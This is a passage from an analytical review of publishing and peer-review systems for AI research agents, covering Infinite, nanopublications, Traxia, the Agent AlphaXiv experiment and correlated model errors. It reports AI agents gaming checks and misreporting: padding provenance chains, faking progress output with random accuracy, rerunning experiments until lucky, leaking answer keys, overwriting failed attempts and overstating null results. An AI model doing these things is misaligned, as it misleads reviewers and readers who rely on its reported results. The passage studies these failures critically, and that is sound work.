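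The laboratory may have closed this gap, but Wang and colleagues' March paper and the April guide both describe karma as coming from votes. An operator with many accounts could still supply those votes, as on Moltbook.

The claim makes more sense as a design goal. Infinite shows the tools and the provenance graph next to each post, so voters can easily take them into account. ScienceClaw's six-hour cycle also includes upvoting other agents' posts, which Moltbook's checklist left out. The laboratory could test the claim with the site's database, which holds both the votes and the graphs. A fair test would exclude votes from accounts with the same owner and compare posts of similar length, because an agent might upvote a long post without opening its graph.

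### Longer chains without more evidence

An agent can easily make its chain longer without learning anything new. For example, it could search the literature, reformat the results, sort them, plot them and summarise the plot, producing five artifacts all based on one search.

When an agent runs several tools in sequence, ScienceClaw automatically records each step as the parent of the next, even if the later tool didn't use the earlier result. If no one builds on an artifact for more than three cycles, the software can also split its contents between two new child artifacts, which makes the graph deeper without changing the data.

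This makes the reported depths hard to interpret. If depth counts artifacts, an average of 2.00 could mean that every derived result comes directly from a raw tool output. If depth counts links, the same average fits four tools run in a row, with depths of 1, 2 and 3 after the starting point, even if the tools had nothing to do with each other. A single careful laboratory measurement could settle whether the SSTR2 peptide binds, but it would have almost no depth.

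Readers on Infinite can open a post's graph and see, for example, that a chain consists of one search and four changes of format. Wang and colleagues also expect posts to combine several tools that check each other, and the software merges results that look redundant. These measures help a person who reads the graph more than an agent that only compares depths. The number of independent data sources would be harder to inflate than the number of steps.

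### Whether anyone contradicted or replicated a claim

Wang and colleagues don't report any use of the "contradict" or "replicate" links. Their diagrams of the four investigations show replies, mentions, comments and artifact exchanges, but no typed links between posts.

Some of the software's rules also work against replication. A request loses half its novelty score once somebody has answered it, so agents prefer supplying missing data to repeating a measurement. ScienceClaw may treat two results with the same parent as redundant if they share more than 70% of their field names. Two runs of the same tool would normally share all of their field names, even if their values differed. When agents combine several artifacts for a new analysis, the newest value in each field replaces older ones. If one run gave a score of −3.2 and a later run gave −3.6, the combined artifact would contain only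 −3.6. Both originals would remain in the agents' own files, but a reader would have to know to look for them.

The four investigations weren't really a fair test of the links, because agents in each study worked on a joint project. They had little reason to publish rival posts and could object in comments instead. An agent can also ask others to explore up to six versions of a request in parallel, which could produce repeated measurements.

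In the urban-growth study, critic agents objected that cities and crystals change over very different timescales and don't optimise the same thing. They also found that removing one central link broke the analogy's network apart. Wang and colleagues report these objections and limit their conclusion to a "constrained formal analogy". They report no objection that the degree sequence adds up to an odd number.

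## Traxia and nanopublications: scientific claims as machine-readable records

A post on Infinite has labelled fields, but it can still mix several claims in one text. Some researchers want to publish each claim as a separate record with its own evidence attached. In *The anatomy of a nanopublication* (2010), Groth, Gibson and Velterop describe the best-known format, which is much older than research agents. They designed it because the same statement often appears in many places, and readers struggle to work out where it came from.

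A nanopublication has three parts. The assertion is the claim, the provenance describes where the claim came from, and the publication information covers who made the record and when. All three consist of triples, which are subject-relation-object statements that a program can search. *Nanopublications* (Kuhn, Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues, 2018) gives an example whose assertion is that a hairy woodpecker ate a bark beetle in a conifer wood in 1962. The provenance links to a 1985 paper, and the publication information links to the software that made the record from a bird-diet database.

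Most nanopublications describe their origins with PROV, a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines an entity as a thing, such as a dataset or a chart, and an activity as something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears responsibility for an entity or activity, and can be a person, an organisation or any running software, so the term is broader than "AI agent". In an example from W3C's *PROV-O* (2013), a man groups government crime data by region and draws a bar chart on behalf of a newspaper. An AI agent could likewise act on behalf of its operator, but Infinite's artifact record has no field for that relationship.

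PROV also separates using something from deriving a result from it. A painting doesn't derive from a colour that the painter mixed but never put on the canvas. ScienceClaw blurs this distinction by automatically making each step the parent of the next. Software can test whether a PROV record is valid, but W3C uses "valid" to mean that the recorded history is consistent, which can also be true of an invented one.

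### A claim about epilepsy, and a later contradiction

In *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022), Bucur, Kuhn and colleagues had 18 researchers turn 15 published claims into nanopublications. One claim was that mutations in the gene STX1B are associated with epilepsy. In plain words, its record looks like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Assertion | In humans, STX1B mutations frequently co-occur with epilepsy |
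| Provenance | Named people formalised the claim from a published paper, using a sentence quoted from it |
| Publication information | The record's creator, and the earlier version that it updates |

The record's web address contains a content hash, so any correction or objection has to be a new record.

Suppose another team later screens many people with STX1B mutations and finds that few have epilepsy. The team would publish its own nanopublication with the opposite assertion, provenance leading to the screening data, and a link marking the first record as disputed. It could also file a review in the format Bucur and colleagues used. There, the team would point to the word "frequently", rate the importance of its objection from 1 to 5, and state whether the authors have to act. The authors could reply in another record that they agree, partly agree or disagree, and could publish a replacement.

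The first record would stay unchanged. That preserves the history, but someone who opens only that record won't see the dispute. To find it, they need a service that searches for later records linking back to the first. A program could find the conflict without any link if both teams used the same identifier for "STX1B mutation". That is far from certain, because authors in the field study had to create new terms for 26 of their 44 concepts.

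### Ten million records from 41 creators

By 2018 the public network held 10,803,231 nanopublications, but Kuhn and colleagues found only 41 distinct creator identifiers in them, a few of which belonged to software tools. Most nanopublications came from existing biomedical databases, and four successive releases of DisGeNET, a database linking genes to diseases, made up 45% of the total. PROV terms appeared in the provenance of 98.95% of the records. So the formats worked well for bulk data, but very few researchers were using them to write up their own findings.

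The format is still in use. Knowledge Pixels' *What is "nano" about nanopublications, and how do they relate to micropublications?* is itself a nanopublication, dated May 13, 2026. *Rosetta Statements* (2024) describes how users of the Open Research Knowledge Graph, a database of research findings, can publish single statements as nanopublications.

Uptake by authors is low partly because formal claims are hard to write. *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (2013) concedes that formal notation may be impractical for most claims, and proposes allowing plain English sentences. Bucur and colleagues invited only people with experience of similar technologies, and still ran 24 help sessions. The participants rated filling in the template at around 3 out of 5 for ease. They were keen to publish such records again (4.05 out of 5), but they had volunteered for the study, and the questionnaire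 didn't go to anyone who had never tried.

The template can also lead authors to state claims more precisely than their evidence supports. "Generally", one of the permitted qualifiers, means in at least 90% of cases, a figure that few papers give. One accepted record states that relative neocortex size "never" affects the size of social groups, a claim that, read literally, no single study could establish. Authors had to do this work, but most of the benefit probably went to people who searched the records later.

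### What Traxia would publish

*Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) presents a publishing system for AI agents as a descendant of nanopublications. Dogah is affiliated with BlackMatrix AI Research, the Accra company developing the system, and with Ghana's University of Mines and Technology.

Traxia's unit is the Verifiable Epistemic Artefact, which is closer to a short paper than to a nanopublication because it can hold many claims. Each claim has a range between 0 and 1 for the author's confidence. A reasoning trace lists the steps that led to the claims, with the premises, rule, conclusion and confidence for each step. The artefact also lists the earlier work it relies on. The agent signs everything with a private key, so later changes are detectable.

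Dogah's worked example comes from a project on depression among 412 Ghanaian students. The first claim is that using social media for more than four hours a day goes with a high score on a depression questionnaire. The trace starts with a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.54 after adjusting for anxiety. The next step is "modus ponens over threshold r > 0.5", and the conclusion is that the claim holds.

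Modus ponens is the rule that if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true. The trace lacks the premise that A implies B. A correlation across all levels of use doesn't test a four-hour cut-off, and the trace gives no reason why 0.5 is enough. Traxia's formula still counts the trace as complete.

Another claim is that a classifier's accuracy score exceeds 0.80. Dogah gives this claim a confidence range of 0.80 to 0.91, which is also the range for the accuracy score. A classifier's accuracy is different from the probability that a claim about it is true, and a form with two numeric boxes doesn't prevent an author from confusing them.

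Traxia combines three numbers into an overall score:

score = 0.4*c* + 0.35*r* + 0.25*t*

Here *c* is the author's average stated confidence, *r* is the share of replications that succeeded, weighted by how closely each followed the original, and *t* is the share of claims with a complete trace. A paper that nobody has tried to replicate gets *r* = 0.5. The student example scores 0.74.

This formula rewards overconfidence. A cautious agent with an average confidence of 0.6, a complete trace and no replications yet would score 0.24 + 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.665. An agent with a complete trace that claimed complete certainty, but whose replications had all failed, would score almost as much, at 0.4 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.65. Dogah set the weights by judgement and plans to calibrate them, but any weight on stated confidence gives agents a reason to exaggerate it. Reviewers are supposed to check for such exaggeration.

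### Review and credit in Traxia

Review in Traxia has four stages. The submitting agent first tests its paper privately against hostile agents from a pool that the platform controls. Specialist agents then assess the methods, and "red team" agents look for flaws and earn reputation when a challenge leads to a revision. A human researcher makes the final decision and publishes the reasons. Traxia also compares the agents' declared training histories, so that an agent can't review a paper if its model is closely related to the author's. For closed models, a person has to vouch for that history and loses reputation if it turns out to be false.

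After publication, Traxia would search for contradictions and put a "Contested Claim" badge on both papers. Readers of the first STX1B claim would then see the dispute, which a nanopublication can't show them by itself. But Dogah counts two claims as contradictory only if their confidence ranges don't overlap, as when a confident claim conflicts with a hesitant one. If both teams were 80% to 90% confident in opposite conclusions, their ranges would be identical and neither paper would get a badge, even though the disagreement would be sharper.

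The search would also take more computing than Dogah estimates. Dogah allows for 500 earlier papers with up to 50 claims each and arrives at 25,000 comparisons, but that covers only one new claim. A new paper with 50 claims would need up to 1.25 million comparisons.

Agents earn credit through citations. An agent has an index of 10 if ten of its papers have at least ten citations each. A citation from the same agent or the same owner counts as a tenth of a citation. The agent could still reach 10 alone by publishing 110 papers, with the last hundred citing each of the first ten. At the speed of FARS, the system that wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, this would take less than twelve days, though the human reviewer would have to approve every paper. Dogah describes no similar discount for successful replications by agents with the same owner.

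Dogah also proposes letting agents stake reputation on a paper. They would lose it if the authors retract the paper and gain more if replications succeed, which would make voting riskier than on Moltbook. The prototype partly implements the record format, agent identities, reasoning traces and scoring formula. The review stages and contradiction search are still in development. Dogah reports no empirical results, so nobody knows whether a Traxia paper is more likely to be right than an ordinary one.

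### Agents as cheap form-fillers

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues on economic grounds for trying structured claims again. Structuring claims by hand took too much work, but AI agents can now do much of it, and checking has become the scarce resource. Yue and colleagues found about 120 checkable claims per paper, so an author who spent ten minutes on each record would need 20 hours. An agent could probably draft them all in minutes.

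The proposals differ on whether to keep the paper. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends two linked records, a readable paper and a machine-readable list of claims and evidence. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) would replace the paper with a package containing the scientific logic, runnable code, the raw outputs behind every claim and a graph of what the agent tried, including failures. For the image classifier that seemed to gain eight points, the graph would show the other ninety-nine tricks only if the agent recorded them.

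However, an agent can fill in a false field as easily as a true one. If the form asks how many runs it made, an agent that made fifty can write "1". A completed, detailed form used to be weak evidence that the author had thought about the answers, because filling it in took effort. Agents can do it with little effort, so a completed form no longer provides that evidence.

*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) addresses this problem in a design for small research groups that use many agents. Each claim must have a scope, and each argument a purpose, a rationale and a verdict, mostly in free text. Software can check only that the agent has written something. Pratt thinks required fields still help because they force an agent to consider what to write, and an agent that ignores a field's intent must do so deliberately. The second point is doubtful, because a language model can produce a sensible-looking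 scope without comparing it with the data or intending to deceive. Pratt accepts that there is no guarantee and leaves the judging to the group's members.

### Recorded and asserted fields

Readers most need to know where a field's content came from. Recorded fields hold metadata that software captured from the run itself, and asserted fields hold what the agent wrote. A record for the image classifier would contain both.

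| Field | Source | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, code version, start and end times | Recorded | Rerun the job with the same settings |
| Hash of the test pictures | Recorded | Hash the file again |
| Accuracy of 78% | Recorded, if the scoring program writes it | Rerun and inspect the scoring program |
| Number of attempts | Recorded only if every run goes through the same software | Compare with the total computing time billed |
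| "Both methods had equal tuning" | Asserted | Read the logs |
| "Works on other kinds of pictures" | Asserted | Test it on other pictures |
| "90% confident" | Asserted | See how many of the agent's earlier 90% claims held up |

Recorded fields deserve more trust than asserted ones only if the agent can't alter the system that records them. A log on the computing provider's server is therefore better evidence than one on the owner's laptop. Some asserted fields can also be partly recorded. For example, if a server timestamps a hypothesis before the experiment starts, the agent can't rewrite it to fit the result, though it could register twenty hypotheses and mention only one.

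Traxia's reasoning trace is asserted by the agent. The signature proves which key signed the trace, but Dogah acknowledges that no outsider can tell whether the agent followed those steps or made them up afterwards. Dogah argues that inventing a convincing trace takes much more work than inventing a result. That may be true for people, but Agent Laboratory has already written code that printed realistic progress messages before reporting a random accuracy. Dogah thinks a full solution will probably require the servers that run the model to commit cryptographically to its reasoning as it happens, and lists this as a medium-term research goal. Such a commitment would make the trace a recorded field, but it would not supply the missing premise in the student example.

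Asserted fields become more useful when a program compares them with recorded ones. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores the claim, its evidence and the result of each check separately. A claim can include the file and field its number came from, so a reviewer can list every claim whose number differs from the one in the file. For ScienceClaw's peptide, a similar check could compare the sequence in the post with the one the agent gave to the weight calculator. This would show whether the agent had calculated the weight of the wrong peptide, but Infinite couldn't run the check because the calculator's full output stays on the agent's computer.

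## The Agent AlphaXiv experiment: 936 agents reviewing one another for twelve weeks

From August 19 to November 12, 2026, 936 AI agents published studies and checked each other's work on Agent AlphaXiv, a preprint server for AI agents. The server made the full output of each calculation public, whereas Infinite leaves it on the agent's own computer. *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים* (בליזובסקי, 2026) reports that every study came with runnable code, raw data and a record linking each number in the paper to the experiment behind it.

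The company alphaXiv, which runs a website for discussing papers, led the experiment and published the results on November 19 in a preprint called *A Society of AI Scientists*. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, credits the preprint to Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors. Schmidgall had earlier built AgentRxiv with Moor, and co-author Markus Buehler had tested ScienceClaw's agents with Wang. So some of the people reporting on the platform built it or had built similar ones.

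### What people decided and what agents did

The experiment began with one human-run laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35. Maier explains in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) that the people in each laboratory set up the hardware, budget and research topics, and were to leave coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Some agents worked on laptops without a graphics chip and others on clusters of NVIDIA's B200 chips, according to *刚刚，alphaXiv甩出AI Agent专属预印本服务器* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

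The agents wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. That is only about ten messages per agent in twelve weeks. But an agent could also check a study without discussing it, by reading the code, opening the data and repeating the experiment.

Most of the experiments trained or examined open-weight language models, which anyone can download, with at most 14 billion parameters. Maier notes that this made every result checkable by running code. The Agent AlphaXiv experiment therefore mostly tested agents on claims that are unusually easy to check, unlike claims about living cells, which can't be rechecked by downloading a file.

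### A ledger of 1.92 million numbers

The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files they came from. If a paper on the image classifier reported 78%, its ledger entry would point to the file the scoring program wrote. The ledger makes a paper's numbers less like asserted fields and more like recorded ones.

The researchers could match 23,811 of the reported statistics to a field in the raw data. 机器之心 reports that 93.8% of these agreed exactly with the saved output. The remaining roughly 1,500 differed mainly in rounding, scaling (0.78 instead of 78, for example) or sign conventions, and the researchers found no invented values among them. This is a good result, since Schmidgall and Moor had caught Agent Laboratory making up numbers in 2025. But there is only one matched statistic for every 80 ledger entries, and agents may report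 the numbers that are easy to match most carefully.

Agents also audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved output files. According to Maier, they reproduced every claim they tested.

Papers by people do far worse in a harder test. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes how an American company had agents try to reproduce the papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, and more than 80% in only eight. Some code was missing files or needed software versions that no longer worked. Four papers depended on models that had gone offline, which is much less of a problem with downloadable models.

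The two audits tested different things, because the company's agents had to get other people's experiments running, while the auditors on Agent AlphaXiv started from saved results. If a script saves a randomly generated accuracy figure to a file, the ledger entry will still be exact and the recomputed headline result will still match.

### Corrections and negative results

Maier reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected themselves before their studies came out, often within hours of announcing a result. They made 32 corrections in total. On Moltbook, by contrast, nine in ten authors never returned to comment under their own posts.

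It is hard to say whether 32 corrections is a lot. People usually find such errors before anyone else has seen the result, so there is no human rate to compare this number with. The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and it comes from one laboratory, whose structured procedure for replicating results may have prompted many of the corrections.

Only 22.6% of the studies, or about 212, reported that their main hypothesis was supported. Maier writes that negative results received as many citations as positive ones once they earned the same credit. Equal credit removes one reason to cheat. Epoch's agents had a score to beat and repeated training runs until they got lucky, but an agent that gets full credit for a negative result gains little by repeating runs that way.

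The human literature seems to be moving the other way. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) analysed 39 million papers and found that claims of no effect became much rarer after the release of ChatGPT. The language models tested in the same work never proposed a null hypothesis (a prediction of no effect) without being asked. Agent AlphaXiv's negative results don't contradict this, because an agent can report that its idea failed without having proposed a null hypothesis.

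### Fifteen minutes at the Journal of Agent Research

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as editor and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or less than four cents each. Its regular referees read only the text of a paper.

Then a credit outage stopped the referees. While it waited, the agent editor read the code of three queued submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch between the code and the claims in all three.

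- One submission used a verifier, a program for judging whether answers are right. The verifier looked the answers up in the answer key.
- One asked a model to discover certain functions, but the prompt already contained them.
- One had a script that overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

Each of these faults might not be visible in the paper. The verifier in the first submission may have made no mistakes, and the paper could report its accuracy truthfully, but the experiment gave no evidence for the important claim that the verifier can judge answers when nobody has an answer key. In the third submission, the output file itself was wrong, so a ledger entry pointing to it would have looked correct.

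A hundred seconds after the editor warned the other agents, one of them audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Those percentages would fit a test of 48 questions, with 44 right answers before and 31 after. If so, the true accuracy without the leak could be between about 50% and 77%. The method might still work a little, but the experiment was too small to tell.

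This is the best example so far of an agent successfully challenging another's claim on a platform for agents. One agent made a specific objection that others could check, and an author acted on it in less than two minutes. An AI author has an advantage here, since a person might have needed a week to find the old code and might have been reluctant to withdraw.

Less reassuringly, the editor looked at the code only because the referees were unavailable, and the journal's normal procedure had not found these faults. Three submissions are too few to give a rate. But if a third of the queue had such gaps, three papers picked at random would all have one only about once in 27 tries, so the true share was probably higher unless the editor had picked papers that looked suspicious. In a separate study, Carnegie Mellon researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers, according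 to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*.

Code and claims also differ in human work. 程 mentions an ICML paper whose main selling point was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters. The released version trained 6.31%, about eight times as many.

### What an objection from a text-only referee is worth

The researchers tested the journal's usual kind of review on 16 drafts with known flaws and on corrected versions of them that disclosed the limitation. Referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of the 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected ones.

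Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a paper has a hidden flaw of this kind, and a text-only referee then objects to it. The reader can work out how worried to be by applying the same rates of objection to 1,600 papers, a total that gives whole numbers.

| | Flawed | Corrected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 480 | 1,120 | 1,600 |
| Referee objects | 330 | 700 | 1,030 |
| Referee doesn't object | 150 | 420 | 570 |

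Of the 1,030 papers that draw the objection, 330 (32%) are flawed, so the objection raises the reader's estimate by two percentage points, from 30%. Calculating with odds gives the same result. The starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the objection multiplies them by (11/16)/(10/16) = 1.1, giving 0.47, or a probability of 32%. The lack of an objection is only slightly more informative, because 150 of the 570 papers without one (26%) are flawed.

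This referee caught 69% of the hidden flaws for four cents a paper, which would look quite good if the researchers had tested only the flawed drafts.

But sixteen pairs is a small sample. The true objection rates could plausibly be 80% for flawed drafts and 50% for corrected ones, in which case an objection would raise the reader's suspicion from 30% to 41%. The referees might not be able to tell the two kinds of draft apart at all.

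The corrected drafts were also an especially hard comparison because they still had a limitation and described it, so the referee could find the objection in the paper itself. The journal's editor said text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Papers that never had the weakness might draw the objection less often. If referees raised it against only a quarter of such papers, the objection would lift a 30% suspicion to 54%. The test therefore shows that these referees are bad at recognising an honest correction, but not how well they would do on a mix of good and bad papers.

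There are other reasons not to expect much. When Luo and colleagues' auditor had only the paper, a flag from it would raise a 30% suspicion only to 31%. The Agent AlphaXiv researchers also tested 21 text-only judge setups against text with its words scrambled, and Maier reports that all 21 failed. A judge that can't reliably distinguish a paper from a shuffled copy is presumably responding to something other than the argument, such as vocabulary or length. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, describes a preprint in which different models' recommendations on the same papers varied by a factor of six.

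Other evidence favors AI reviewers. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* (2026) reports that a leading social sciences professor set out to prove the value of human reviews and found the AI reviews better every time. Both findings can be true. An AI referee may give an author better comments than a person would and still be unable to detect that a script overwrites wrong answers. A human referee who read only the text couldn't detect it either.

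### 276 criticisms run as code

A guest editor at the journal instead took 276 criticisms that referees had made of 43 papers, turned each one into a script, and ran the scripts on the data the authors had deposited.

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the paper's headline conclusion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 | 49% |
| Minor | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| All | 276 | 101 | 37% |

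These results are compatible with the audits, in which every headline claim held up, because the two checks used different calculations. The audits repeated each paper's original calculation on the saved outputs and got the same answer. The guest editor's scripts made a different calculation, such as the one a referee thought the author should have made, so a conclusion could pass an audit and still fail this check.

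When scripts tested the text-only referees' criticisms, the major ones overturned a headline result more than twice as often as the minor ones, so the referees had some idea of which problems mattered. They couldn't establish from the text that a problem was real, but they could suggest what to check with a script. Since a review costs four cents, this is a sensible way to divide the work.

The 49% needs careful interpretation, though, because an analyst who is looking for a way to overturn a result can often find one. Independent analysts in the SCORE project weren't trying to refute anyone, yet they departed from the original conclusion about a quarter of the time. The 20% for minor criticisms is no higher than that. A useful control would have been to run scripts for criticisms picked at random, or taken from a different paper, and count how many headline results were overturned.

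It is also unclear how many of the 43 papers failed. Each received 6.4 tested criticisms on average, so the 101 successful criticisms could be spread across nearly all the papers or concentrated in 15 or 20 weak ones.

### When "no significant effect" becomes "no effect"

The agents were worst at interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, they treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect, according to Maier. That is about 375 studies, or 40% of everything the agents published.

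The image classifier shows why this is a mistake. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points, and a trick raises average accuracy by two points. An agent compares five runs with the trick to five runs without it. The standard error of the difference is 3 × √(2/5), or about 1.9 points, so the agent would mistake the gain for noise more than four times in five. It would need about 36 runs of each version to detect the gain four times in five.

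An agent can conclude from five runs only that the trick's effect is probably between a modest loss and a fairly large gain. If it instead writes "the trick has no effect", it has published a false claim based on correct numbers. The figures will match the ledger, and an audit will reproduce them. Other agents may then stop working on a trick that helps.

Equal credit for negative results could make this worse. It gives an agent less reason to look for a lucky run, but also less reason to do the other 31 runs. Kirgis's agents also gave up on their approaches with most of their time left. One remedy would be to give a null result full credit only if its confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out any effect that people would care about. Software could check for the interval, but somebody would still have to decide how large an effect matters.

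The journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. If its text-only referees did the flagging, some of those flags are probably wrong, because these referees often objected to problems already stated in the papers.

Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a model's provider returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The program had presumably counted each refused request as a failed attempt. An agent that opened a few of the raw replies would have seen error messages instead of answers, so the requirement to deposit raw data helps catch this kind of mistake if someone checks the data.

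### Agent papers and human preprints

The researchers compared 202 of the agents' studies with matched human-written preprints from the same months. They removed the author information and had two Gemini models score the full texts on a ten-point scale.

| Criterion | Agents' average lead over people |
|---|---|
| Claim calibration (whether claims match the evidence) | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
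| Reproducibility detail | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage over humans in rigour came from the first laboratory, which had a structured replication procedure. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human ones, and the difference was not significant. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) summarises the study as finding that agents produced more rigorous research than humans, which is too broad.

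One laboratory seems to dominate the comparison. The human papers averaged 7.00 out of 10 for rigour, so even perfect agent papers could lead by only three points on average. The actual average lead was two points. If the other 34 laboratories had no lead in rigour, and the human papers matched to each laboratory had similar average scores, the first laboratory must have supplied at least two thirds of the 202 agent papers. The other 34 would then have contributed fewer than 70 between them. Finding "no significant difference" in a group that small is weak evidence of equality, for the same reason that five training runs are.

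The result still suggests that what a laboratory requires of its agents affects how rigorous the written paper appears more than whether the author is a person or a machine. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had randomly chosen which laboratories used the procedure, since the first laboratory may also have had different models, topics or operators.

The judges are another weakness. They read only text and couldn't run code or inspect figures. They could see that a paper mentioned seeds, confidence intervals and limitations, but an agent can add those mentions in seconds. At Agents4Science, an earlier Gemini model's scores differed from a human expert's by 2.7 points on average, which is more than any gap in the table. The lead in claim calibration is particularly hard to reconcile with the agents' abstracts, because most of those that reported a null result treated non-significance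 as proof of no effect. The first laboratory's papers may have avoided this error, or the judges may have missed it.

Models may be even less reliable on novelty. Evans had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated research ideas based on their own papers, and found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. So the true novelty deficit could easily be larger or smaller than the small one measured here, 0.39 points.

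### New problems, few new methods

A closer comparison in one field showed a much larger gap. Continual learning, which means training a model on new tasks without making it forget the old ones, was the agents' most popular subject. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 papers on the subject that major conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

| | Agents' studies | Human papers |
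|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built themselves, and stopped there. Maier writes that when agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

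Part of this gap comes from the choice of human papers. Conferences select for new methods that beat old ones, while the agents' studies had passed no such filter. A comparison with all human preprints on continual learning would probably show a smaller gap, although it would have to shrink a great deal to disappear. It is also partly a good thing that only 11% of the agents' papers claim to beat the best existing method, since baseline tuning and lucky seeds produce many such claims.

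Some individual findings were more promising. 机器之心 describes a study in which a model used the prompt cache (the stored intermediate results from processing a prompt) of a second model that had gone through reinforcement learning. Without changing its own weights, the first model achieved 86% of the second model's improvement on MATH-500. In another study, the cache entries where a model had first stored a fact were deleted. With a small trained adapter, the model could still recover the fact from traces elsewhere in the cache in 83% to 94% of tests on artificial lists.

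A few agents reached results similar to those in later human papers, on how self-distillation fails and on whether the features found inside a model recur. This agreement supports the results more strongly than an audit of saved files could, because a different team with different code is unlikely to have made the same programming error. But it covers only those few results, and with 936 studies on popular topics, some overlap with human papers was likely.

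The agents cited each other, but their citation chains were no deeper than a random baseline would predict. In controlled trials, agents that could see the others' scores tended to gather around whichever idea was ahead early on, and tried fewer alternatives. On platforms that display karma or leaderboards, an early result that is wrong but scores well may therefore lead more agents to build on it and fewer to try the alternatives that could expose it. Agents from the same model families also shared blind spots, so even a large group of them might miss the error.

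### What the public archive leaves out

According to Maier, the public archive contains manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs. This is more than any of the earlier platforms published, and it lets an outsider repeat most of the tests above, including those involving the 276 scripts.

Two kinds of record are missing from that list. One is the instructions that operators gave their agents. People were supposed to stay out of the coding, debugging and editing. Without the instructions, an outsider can't tell how closely the 35 laboratories followed that rule, or how much of a good idea was already in the research topic a person had chosen.

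The other is the agents' execution traces, the step-by-step logs of everything they ran. The ledger traces the numbers in a paper back to their source, so an attempt that an agent left out of its paper would have no entry. The high share of negative results suggests that agents weren't hiding failures on a large scale, but a reader would need the execution traces to be sure that no failed attempts were left out of a particular paper with a positive result.

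## Experiments on shared errors and the spread of cheating among agents

aiXiv accepts a paper when three of five language models vote for it, and most platforms for agents rely on agents to check each other. Five reviewers seem safer than one, because a mistake that one of them misses may be obvious to another. But if they all tend to miss the same mistakes, the extra votes add little. Agents on an open platform also read and copy each other's work, so they can pick up bad habits from it.

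### Models that are wrong together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. One dataset had 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and another had 349 models answering 12,032. When two models both got a question wrong in the first dataset, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. In the second, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were also correlated in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions.

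Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a tempting wrong option would attract people too, so even unrelated reviewers would agree more often than chance. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Better reviewers may therefore be less independent of each other. Models acting as judges also overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

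### How much a panel is worth

Count a reviewer's error on a paper as 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let *r* be the average correlation between two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always fail together. If each error has variance σ², the average error of *n* reviewers has variance (σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). A panel of independent reviewers would have the same variance if its size were

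*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five reviewers with *r* = 0.6 are therefore equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent reviewers. Fifty would be equivalent to only about 1.6, and the limit for any number of reviewers is 1/*r*, or about 1.7. Halving the correlation to 0.3 helps more than adding reviewers, since it makes the original five equivalent to about 2.3.

The 60% that Kim, Garg and colleagues found covers only questions that both models got wrong. It is not a value of *r*, which also depends on how often one model is wrong and the other is right.

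The formula assumes that the reviewers are about equally accurate and that their votes count equally. It describes how much the panel's average varies, but it can't be used to calculate how often the majority is right or how often everyone is wrong. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 20% of flawed papers. If their errors were independent, all five would miss only one flawed paper in 3,125. If they acted as a single reviewer on 60% of papers and independently on the rest, *r* would be 0.6 and all five would miss 12% of flawed papers. Other patterns of overlap with the same *r* give different figures, such as 8%.

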